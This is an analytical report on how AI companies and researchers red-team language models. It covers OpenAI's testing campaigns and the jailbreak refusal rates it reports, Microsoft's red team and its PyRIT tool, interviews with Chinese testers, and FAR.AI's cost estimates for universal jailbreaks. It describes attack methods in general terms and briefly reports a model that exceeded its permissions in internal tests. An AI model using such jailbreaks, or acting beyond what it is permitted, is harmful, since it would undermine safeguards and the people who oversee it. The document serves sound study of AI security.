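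A jailbreak that works on a late version is a real weakness, because that version has the refusals and filters that customers will meet. But if a tester finds one four days before the launch, the publisher has to rush a repair, postpone the launch or release the chatbot with a known flaw. Even a nearly finished version may lack some protections, such as the monitoring that leads OpenAI to ban an account. All the protections are in place only after release, when the public is already using the chatbot.

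OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that testers may try several versions of a model during one campaign, as they did with GPT-4o. This eases the trade-off but takes more of the testers' time, because they must recheck whether their earlier findings still hold.

OpenAI then chooses the testers' instructions and interface. To discover unknown risks, it gives them open-ended instructions. For a more structured test, it specifies the areas to test, the kind of attacker to imagine and the form of the report. Through an API, testers can write programs that send many requests, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used a platform where testers see several answers side by side and answer set questions about them. This produces tidier data but leaves testers less room to follow an odd result.

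Testers usually record each finding in a set format that includes the exchange, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. OpenAI then checks whether one of its policies covers the example and whether the model broke that policy. If no policy applies, it can write one or change how it wants the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and in that case the company uses its own view to decide what happens to the model.

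Testers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a problem that did not fit neatly under an existing rule. This could help a fraudster, but it was also a fault, because the assistant was supposed to use only its preset voices. OpenAI built protections and a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voice. It also reused the testers' recordings, which covered many accents, to check how well the model worked for different speakers.

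The last step is to turn the testers' findings into tests that OpenAI can repeat without them. Testers of DALL-E 3, for example, found gaps in how it handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on some of theirs. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each bad request or rewritten it acceptably. This made the test much larger, but it still depended on what a few people had thought to try.

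### Cost, expertise and other limits

Ahmad and colleagues write that this form of red-teaming takes a lot of money and staff time, and that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do it at scale. They don't say how much it costs. The expense is one reason they want to turn as many findings as possible into automated tests, which are quicker and cheaper to repeat.

They also expect the work to need more expertise as models improve. Judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes more expertise than recognising an insult, so OpenAI brought in scientists to assess o1's protocols for biological experiments. Testers may also need longer to find a jailbreak as defences improve. If both trends continue, each finding will take more hours from people who are harder to hire.

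The work can harm the testers too, because they have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Red-teaming may also create dangerous knowledge, since a leaked jailbreak can help people misuse the model. Early access to a model may give testers with their own research or business interests an unfair advantage over others in their field.

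Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that results go out of date as models change. They conclude that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find.

### From six months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its safety testing. According to Investing.com's summary of that report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4, while testers had days for o3, OpenAI's new model at the time. It attributes the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety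 tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said "It's reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

Five months earlier, OpenAI had published an argument that could justify shorter campaigns. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that automated tests built from human findings would make later testing faster. A company that can rerun its old attacks automatically does not need to pay people to repeat them by hand. But this argument is weakest for a model with new abilities, and Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers especially useful where reliable benchmarks do not yet exist.

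The report relies on unnamed sources and covers all safety evaluation, not just red-teaming. The six months for GPT-4 is calendar time, so if testers worked only part-time, their hours fell by less than the dates suggest. Even so, a few days leave testers little time to work out why an idea failed and try a better one. People who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's bounties reported that these took 27 hours or more on average.

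OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute, which examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, could not complete some of its evaluations and said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

### Old jailbreaks, automated attackers and returning testers

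OpenAI now keeps the jailbreaks from previous testing periods and tries them on each new model to check that earlier repairs still hold, a practice called regression testing. It found no material regressions on Astra. The old cyber jailbreaks also failed to produce a qualifying attack on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Because attackers alter jailbreaks that have stopped working, OpenAI also tried systematic variations on established attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on the benchmark.

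Regression tests make a short campaign more valuable because its findings keep protecting later models. These tests cannot find new kinds of attack, so OpenAI also uses automated attackers. One of them is GPT-Red, an AI model that looks for new ways to make other models misbehave. OpenAI trained it by having it compete in repeated rounds of attack and defence.

OpenAI's internal searches found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. One measured part of this automated work took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. That figure excludes the computing the attackers used, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also promised to keep automated red-teaming running throughout GPT-5.6's deployment, which is the clearest departure from the pattern of a single exercise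 before release.

Outside testing has also become more regular. OpenAI writes that the four private organisations have tested its models over several launches, which gives them time to learn its policies and improve their methods. ControlPlane, a security company that does such work, has published a case study, *OpenAI*, that covers GPT-4o, o3-mini and two products, Operator and Deep Research. OpenAI has also red-teamed jointly with government institutes in the US and UK, and it has a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks. These arrangements fit Lama Ahmad's description of red-teaming as a continuous process, given in OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024).

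None of the four organisations found a jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid without making the model much worse at the task. The second condition excludes jailbreaks that confuse a model so badly that its help is worth little. Unlike ordinary customers, the testers had an API that showed them at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt.

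OpenAI's internal red-teamers had more information than the outside testers. They could read the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes before it answers. That may be why they found new jailbreaks when the outside organisations reported none that qualified. The outside testers may also have had less time, a stricter standard to meet, or a version in which OpenAI had already fixed the flaws. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made, so readers cannot use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on how often such jailbreaks occur.

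### Astra's 91.5% refusal rate

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model had refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI ran them on each model without the filters it uses in service. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

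The choice of prompts may explain part of this result. OpenAI had instructed the attackers to get past earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those models should be expected to do badly as a result. It also trained Astra to resist attacks of this kind. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise the attackers used in training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

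The 91.5% rate is per prompt, and an attacker can try more than one. If ten prompts each had an independent chance of success at the tested rate, Astra would refuse all ten about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41), and Sol about 0.5% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a customer would also have to get past the filters that OpenAI left out of the test. Astra also did better than earlier models on a separate OpenAI test, in which attackers adapted over several turns and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt.

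Outside organisations also measured improvements, though by smaller margins and on different tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. The stricter safeguards also reduced the share of harmless requests that got through, from 99% to 95.3%. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks hidden in outside material. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI published both sets of results in its own system card. They support its claim that Astra is harder to misuse, but neither includes a repeat of the cyber test that produced the 91.5% figure.

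## Inside a company: Microsoft's AI red team

A company's internal red team stays on after a launch, unlike the outside testers OpenAI recruits for one. Microsoft's AI red team is a useful example because its members have published a detailed account of their work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 campaigns, which the team calls operations. The account is Microsoft's own, and the company has a commercial interest in appearing careful.

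Microsoft officially set up its AI red team in 2018, building on red-teaming it already did. The team first looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that could fool the machine-learning systems of the time. Its work grew after ChatGPT came out in 2022 and Microsoft began to build language models into its products, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. Microsoft reports that before that release, dozens of experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks in the chatbot. For example, 36 people working 500 hours in total would average about 14 hours each, or less than two working days.

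Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give the team's size. Their paper has 26 authors, but some of them may work elsewhere in Microsoft, and some of the team may not be authors. CTech's *Microsoft builds AI Red Team in Israel as cyber risks accelerate* reports that a new Israeli red team, inside the company's internal security organisation, already has several dozen specialists. RCPmag's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reports that nearly 350 employees worked on "responsible AI", 129 of them full-time. Microsoft uses that term for its work on harms such as bias and dangerous advice, and red-teaming is only one part of that work.

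The team's range of skills is clearer than its headcount. Microsoft says the team added a neuroscientist, a linguist, a national security specialist and others when it began to test for social harms as well as security flaws. In an account published by SC Media, the team says its members are fluent in 17 languages, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu. They work separately from the people who build the technology. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps them define harmful content.

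### More than 100 operations a year

The 80 operations took place between 2021 and October 2024 and covered over 100 products. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team ran more than 100 operations in 2025 alone, or about two a week, a 1.5-fold increase on the year before.

These totals don't measure the effort put into each operation. A hundred operations would keep about nine people busy for a year if a typical one took two people two weeks, or about 65 people if it took five people six weeks.

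Even 100 operations cover only a small part of what Microsoft releases. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about 25 for every operation. The two counts are for different periods and one operation can test several products, but the central red team probably doesn't attack most new features before they reach customers. Microsoft reserves the team for new, high-impact technologies and risks. Product teams assess their own releases, and other central staff run standard measurements.

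Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that a red team decide what to test by starting with the possible harms and working backwards to how an adversary could cause them. They consider what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may lack the biological knowledge to help anyone make a weapon, so testing it for that would waste time. One customer might use a language model to write stories while another uses the same model to summarise patients' records. The second use deserves more attention because a mistake could do more damage.

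For capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires staff to take the further step of modeling how the harm might come about. These threat models guide the red-teaming. The company also uses open-ended red-teaming to look for risks not yet on its list.

### What happens in an operation

The team describes every operation by naming the system under test, the person the testers imitate, the steps they take, the weakness they exploit and the harm that could result. The person being imitated does not have to be hostile, as these five published cases show.

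| System | Whom the testers imitated | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | A malicious user | Help with illegal activities |
| Language model connected to speech software | A scammer | The ability to talk people into a scam |
| Chatbot | A user in distress | Replies that could harm someone's mental health |
| Image generator | An ordinary user | Gender stereotypes |
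| Video-processing application | An attacker | Access to internal resources |

To test the image generator, the team wrote descriptions of everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. The model draws a different picture every time, so the team sent it each description 50 times and then labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures are enough to find a strong tendency but not to rule out exceptions. Even if all 50 bosses were men, the model might still draw a woman up to about 6% of the time, by the rule of three.

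A bounty for jailbreaks would pay nothing for this kind of fault, because finding it doesn't require getting past a safeguard. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it, and they criticise safety research for concentrating on the attacker.

The weakness in the video application was in an outdated piece of video software, not in the AI model. The software had a known type of security flaw that an attacker could have used to reach internal resources. Testers who could only type prompts into a chatbot would have been unlikely to find it. The team looks for such faults because customers use the whole product, including its databases, filters and connections to other software, and a real attacker will target whichever part is weakest.

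The red team is responsible only for identifying risks. Product teams have the resources to fix them, and in the video case they updated the software and isolated it from the network. Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025) calls red-teaming the first step, after which other programmes measure and manage the risks. But the team sometimes returns to attack the repaired system, as it did over several rounds with Phi-3, a family of Microsoft language models. This takes longer than a single campaign, but it tests the repairs, which can introduce new faults.

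### PyRIT and the limits of automation

As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), which Microsoft released in 2024 for anyone to use. The tool supplies sets of prompts, rewrites them in many forms, runs attacks over several turns of conversation and scores the replies. An operator who has found one worrying answer can use it to try hundreds of variations and estimate how often the model fails. IT Brief Australia reports that a newer Microsoft tool, RAMPART, turns the red team's findings into repeatable tests.

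PyRIT can use one AI model to judge another's replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where a confident answer may be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. The red team has brought in specialists for several operations. Microsoft researchers have since found serious problems with the validity of AI judges and of common red-teaming metrics.

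People also have to judge what a reply would mean to someone from another culture. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the models' safety training was only in English, they refused harmful requests and resisted jailbreaks surprisingly well in the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume this holds for languages with less training text, or that every culture will agree on what is harmful.

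Some judgments depend on an emotional reaction. In the operation on users in distress, testers played people who had lost a relative or were thinking of harming themselves, and then judged whether the chatbot's answers were acceptable. Experts in psychology, sociology and medicine are helping the team write guidelines for this. Like OpenAI, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend mental health support for testers. They also say testers should be free to step away from disturbing material.

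### Who counts as a professional red-teamer

Companies describe their testers in terms that are hard to compare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 mentions "professional red-teamers", and in June 2026 a commenter on an online forum asked whether that meant anything more than people paid for the task. The commenter thought the phrase suggested full-time specialists at a firm with demanding standards, and worried that if it only meant paid testers, it could make the testing sound more thorough than it was.

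The question is reasonable, because companies pay for very different kinds of red-teaming. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk crowdworkers in 2022, while Microsoft pays a permanent team that may test the same product several times. The commenter also wondered whether red-teamers earn more for finding flaws, whether they improve with experience, and how they compare with today's AI models at producing jailbreaks. Those answers would be better evidence of a test's quality than the word "professional" is.

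Companies also differ in what they describe. Microsoft's account is strongest on methods and on the product surrounding a model. OpenAI has described what its internal red-teamers can see, and Anthropic has reported internal tests of its safeguards. None of these accounts shows whom the testers report to or whether they can delay a launch, which matters most when a test finds serious problems.

### Seventeen interviews in China

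*Organization Matters* comes closer to answering those questions, though for different companies. Its three researchers, at Syracuse University, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They found the first participants through social and professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Ten worked at technology companies, and most of the rest were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience in the job. After two trial interviews, the other 15 averaged 46 minutes.

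The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. This is a good way to learn how people experience their work, but it can't show how common those experiences are. The participants were mostly young men, the companies are anonymous, and people who agree to talk about their jobs may have more complaints than those who don't. The study also provides no direct evidence about Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic.

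Much of the trouble came from testing too late. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after the software was finished, and four described testing just before its public release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delay. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders, or blue team, win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found a deep flaw in a weather-prediction system. Managers first thought some of the false disaster reports the team had produced might be useful for publicity, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

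Companies also had reasons to limit their safety work. An engineer at an online retailer said regulators were unlikely to single out her company when violations were common across the industry. It therefore wanted to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. Some red teams in the study tested mainly for words on lists supplied by managers or the government, one of which had 4,000 to 5,000 terms. A model can pass such a test and still give harmful advice that uses none of the listed words. One team, which was testing an AI therapy product, took a broader view of its responsibilities and arranged for a human counsellor to see test users who showed signs of distress.

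When the researchers asked whom the red team was protecting, participants gave vague and differing answers. One named teenagers, another named people who are easily misled, and a third named only the customers of the company's shopping platform. Few red teams used research on actual users to decide which harms to test for.

Management often gave the red-teamers little support. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies provided no formal psychological help, although some staff had to label violent or pornographic images. At one company, managers gradually moved this work from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

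The interviewees also relied less on automation than Microsoft's team does. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which participants described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. A team of four interns probably can't afford to build a tool around its own operations, as Microsoft did.

### Inside knowledge and its blind spots

The case for internal teams is that they know the system best and can work on it continuously. Victoria Westerhoff, then director of Microsoft's red team, told a workshop in October 2024 that understanding a product well helps testers understand the harm it could do, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra fits this view. Its internal red-teamers had more success than the outside organisations, though they also had more information, which a company can give its own staff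 more easily than outsiders.

Microsoft's rising number of operations and its repeated rounds on Phi-3 show that a company can red-team continuously, but the interviews in China show that having permanent staff doesn't guarantee it. An employee who first sees a product two weeks before its release has much the same problem as an outsider on a short contract.

Familiarity can also make testers predictable. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults related to that training and become less creative. Another had a manager who discouraged attacks already described online, assuming the engineers must have fixed them. That could leave old weaknesses untested, a problem OpenAI's regression tests are meant to solve.

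Internal teams may also lack non-technical skills. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most employee red-teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, and that most testing is still in English. A tester without legal training may not notice that a chatbot's advice to a tenant is wrong, and one who doesn't know a region's history may miss an insult that local people would recognise.

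Majumdar and colleagues take the point about missing skills from earlier research and did not survey red teams themselves. Microsoft's 17 languages and mix of specialists suggest that a large company can do better than they describe. Even so, Phi-3.5 was tested in four languages, which is few for a model that people around the world can download.

Majumdar and colleagues complain more broadly that companies mostly look for faults in a finished model. They want red-teamers to be involved from the start, when they could ask whether a problem needs AI at all, until the company retires the system. Microsoft partly addresses this criticism by examining whole products, but a team whose formal task is to identify a product's risks will find it harder to ask whether the product should exist. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would be difficult to coordinate and that methods from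 computer security may not transfer well to AI.

In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft now says that some of the most serious failures require expertise "that no single internal team can fully replicate on its own". It also announces a network of outside specialists and unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. In the year covered by its transparency report, the company also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. Microsoft was promoting a new programme, so it had a reason to stress the limits of working alone, but a company with an established red team has little to gain from exaggerating that team's weaknesses.

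### Can insiders stop a launch?

Feffer and colleagues suspected that an internal team might never recommend stopping a release. The Chinese interviews provide some support for this, since several testers felt pressure to go easy on a product once their findings threatened its schedule. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, made a related criticism at the 2024 workshop: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

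Employees may also reasonably wonder how much unwelcome news they can give the company that pays them, because they can see what happens to groups whose work slows others down. In 2023 Microsoft confirmed that it had dissolved its Ethics and Society team, which had pioneered responsible AI at the company. This was not a red team, and Microsoft said it based the decision on which organisational structures worked best.

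Microsoft's red team hands its findings to product teams, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe it as having the power to stop a launch. Microsoft has other bodies that review releases. In 2023 it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that examined the most advanced models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. A council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer oversees the wider responsible AI programme. A red team without a veto can still affect a launch if bodies like these receive its findings directly and are willing to act on them.

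OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that internal testing can stop a launch. In September 2026 the company shelved the model's public release, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared had led a company to withhold a model.

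The decision shows that OpenAI's management will sometimes accept a large commercial cost because of what its own tests find. It is weaker evidence about red teams, because other staff also run routine internal evaluations, and managers may act on a result without anyone recommending that they stop. The model OpenAI held back was a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release earlier that month, so it still had a flagship model. A young company with a single product and little money might have decided differently.

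Cases where managers overrule their testers are much harder to find. Outsiders can notice when a planned model fails to appear, but if a company launches a model despite its red team's recommendation to delay, they see an ordinary launch unless an insider discloses the recommendation. A team may also persuade developers to fix a fault early enough that the release date doesn't change. There is therefore no reliable way to estimate from the public record how often internal red teams ask for a delay or get one.

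## What automated attacks cost: FAR.AI's security leaderboard

OpenAI reports its automated attacks in hours of computing, not dollars, so outsiders can't tell what they cost. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published dollar figures for attacks on models from four companies. Its leaderboard ranks the models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It covers forbidden requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

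FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. Anthropic's bounties were stricter, since participants had to get answers to all eight or ten questions.

### Four models and 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that software can combine into more than 100 million attacks. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. FAR.AI sent each attack through the developer's API as a fixed message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up.

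Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 forbidden requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. *AI Security Leaderboard* calls this prohibitively expensive, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per area, or 40 in total. If an attack worked on at least half the requests in an area, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones there, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model, a ninth of the full number.

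FAR.AI tested all four models under nearly the same conditions, but it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the others. In the first stage, it also ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the other two at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting worked against the two models that turned out to be strongest.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
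|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference on the weaker models but produced nothing on Fable 5 and Sol. On Grok, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Random search would have needed about 6,000 attacks to find as many universal jailbreaks as the expert, if its success rate had stayed the same. The expert mostly improved attacks on weak points that random search had also found.

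An index from the security vendor F5 puts two of these models in the same order, with Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026).

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. The expert-built attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was as easy or easier to break in the other four areas.

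### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI calculated each average by dividing its spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. That money paid for the model's input and output text at the developer's API prices. It did not cover grading the answers, building the toolkit or paying the 11 people FAR.AI lists as technical contributors.

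An attacker without the toolkit would have to build one or work by hand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges this and explains that the figures measure the difficulty of the search, not the market price of a jailbreak. They also apply only if the developer doesn't notice thousands of forbidden requests from one customer and close the account.

The prices also depend on how they are calculated. In its announcement, FAR.AI reports that a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok cost $24, which makes cyber the model's weakest area. The technical report also gives a more careful estimate, which adjusts for attacks that are nearly the same. It assumes an attacker who screens attacks quickly one at a time, confirms each promising one on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. By this method the cyber jailbreak costs $206, and chemistry is the cheapest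 area at $102. An attacker who skips the quick screening pays roughly five to eleven times as much. The models rank in the same order under all these methods, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

The $14,200 figure is a lower limit based on the rule of three. It is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break. It also grows with the number of attacks tried. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random attacks without success, the limit would have roughly doubled, although the models would have been no safer. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's press release, describes a gap of more than a hundredfold between the most and least robust models, and that gap would have doubled too.

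Even after 1,000 random combinations have all failed, up to about 3 in 1,000 combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, by the rule of three. Among 100 million combinations, that would be up to 300,000.

FAR.AI also goes further than its data when it claims in its announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every area. In the technical report, a jailbreak counts as universal if it works in any one area, and most of the universal jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one. None of the jailbreaks found by random search was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

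But the grading probably made the counts too low. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, and by those labels the automated graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% mark.

### The four parts of the bill

The cost of an automated campaign includes writing the attacks, running the target model, grading its answers and having people check the grades. FAR.AI's headline price covers only running the target model. *AUTORISE*, by Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri of Microsoft (2026), gives a fuller cost for attacks developed by an AI coding agent. Its two runs cost $115.85 in API fees and took about 15.4 hours.

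| Part of the bill | Gautam and colleagues | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attacks | Almost nothing for generating prompts | Random combinations, plus one red-teamer's time |
| Running the target | Part of the 28–46% not spent on grading | About $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini in the random search |
| Grading the answers | 54–72% of spending | Three automated graders, outside the headline price |
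| Checking by people | None paid for; 1,100 existing labels reused | 720 labels from five staff and a review by two outside firms, outside the headline price |

Grading was Gautam and colleagues' largest expense, at $63 to $83 for the two runs combined. Three AI models from different companies each read every prompt and answer in full, and an attack counted as a success if at least two of them judged it successful. Using a single judge would have cost less, but its mistakes would have directly affected the results.

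The $115.85 doesn't include human labeling because Gautam and colleagues checked their judges against existing human labels from three public datasets. FAR.AI had to produce its own 720 labels. If each took five minutes, the work took 60 hours, or $6,000 at $100 an hour, which is more than the random search cost on either Grok or Gemini.

Each successful attack also cost more in the run against harder targets. The first run, against four models with moderate defences, cost $41.07 and produced 579 successful attacks, or about 7 cents each. The second, against two stronger models, cost $74.78 and produced 258, or about 29 cents each. Trying the finished attacks on another model cost $1 to $3.

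### Why cheap runs don't settle the matter

Many academic tests are cheap partly because their targets are easy to run and poorly protected. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) developed the attacks in *AGENTICRED* on open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which they ran themselves. These models are much smaller than the companies' flagships and lack the filters and account monitoring of a commercial service. Yuan and colleagues also tried the resulting attacks on commercial models, but the low cost of searching for attacks on a small model doesn't show what the same search would cost on a protected one.

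Fixed attacks can also miss weaknesses that an attacker would find by adapting. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations in which the attacker responded to the model's refusals. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. The rate against Anthropic's models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%, whereas Amazon's Nova models were harder to break in conversation, so the two methods ranked the models differently.

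FAR.AI's leaderboard may have a similar blind spot, because its scripted follow-ups don't depend on what the model has said. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target because, it said, each one needs a long and expensive search against the live model. Its earlier work shows how much this omission could matter. *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, a list of FAR.AI's research, describes a 2025 test of layered filters in which conventional attacks never succeeded, but one designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol are good evidence that these models resist common, fixed attacks, but much weaker evidence that they would resist an attacker who studies one model for weeks.

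### The price of a three-hour task

Testing an AI agent costs far more than testing a chatbot, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks in software, science and business, with up to three hours for each. It tested ability and involved no attacks, but a red team that attacks an agent over several hours has to pay for similarly long runs.

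At public prices, the average attempt cost $48. Running all 77 tasks once cost between $285 for the cheapest model and $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra, the most successful. Astra's attempts cost an average of $101 when they succeeded and $664 when they failed, so the average failed attempt cost almost six times as much as both runs by Gautam and colleagues.

The cost per hour rises during a task because the agent resends a growing record of its work at every step. The third hour accounted for 51% of the spending, compared with 18% for the first. Li and colleagues did not include discounts that some providers give for repeated text, so real bills may be lower.

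Stopping early would save money but change the results. Of the tasks the models solved, 42% took more than an hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. A red team that can afford only short attempts may likewise miss failures that appear late in a task.

Other agent tests from 2026 vary widely in price:

- *FutureSim* (2026) reports about $50 to $150 per simulation for two cheaper models, and suggests that the most expensive ones might cost around ten times as much through an API as through the monthly subscriptions its researchers used. Grading more than 10,000 answers cost less than $50.
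- *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through a set of coding tasks at anything from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, depending on the tasks and the model.
- *Video2World* (2026) ran nine agents on 222 tasks for about $9,700, or roughly $5 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 per attempt, compared with $397 in Li and colleagues' test, so the length and design of a task can matter more than the choice of model.

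These prices are mostly for one attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of how often an agent fails. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined eight agent benchmarks and found that most recorded only one attempt per task. Terminal-Bench, an exception, runs each of its 89 tasks five times. Five attempts at each of Li and colleagues' tasks would cost about $153,000 for Astra.

Evidence about rare failures would cost even more. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 tries takes 3,000 attempts, which would cost about $145,000 at the average price of $48 per attempt and almost $1.2 million at Astra's price. At $48 each, the 1.8 million attempts to attack agents in Gray Swan's contest would have cost $87 million, so red teams can work on that scale only with much shorter tasks.

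### When computing is the limit

Computing cost limits tests of agents on long tasks. Li and colleagues stopped each attempt after three hours to save money. *HGM-Dual* (2026), which presents a method for improving agents that plan, found that 1,000 test cases could cost hundreds of dollars, and it gave two rival methods a smaller budget than its own. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, also because of cost. Developers can spend more, and an outside non-profit would struggle to match the computing that OpenAI used to attack GPT-5.6.

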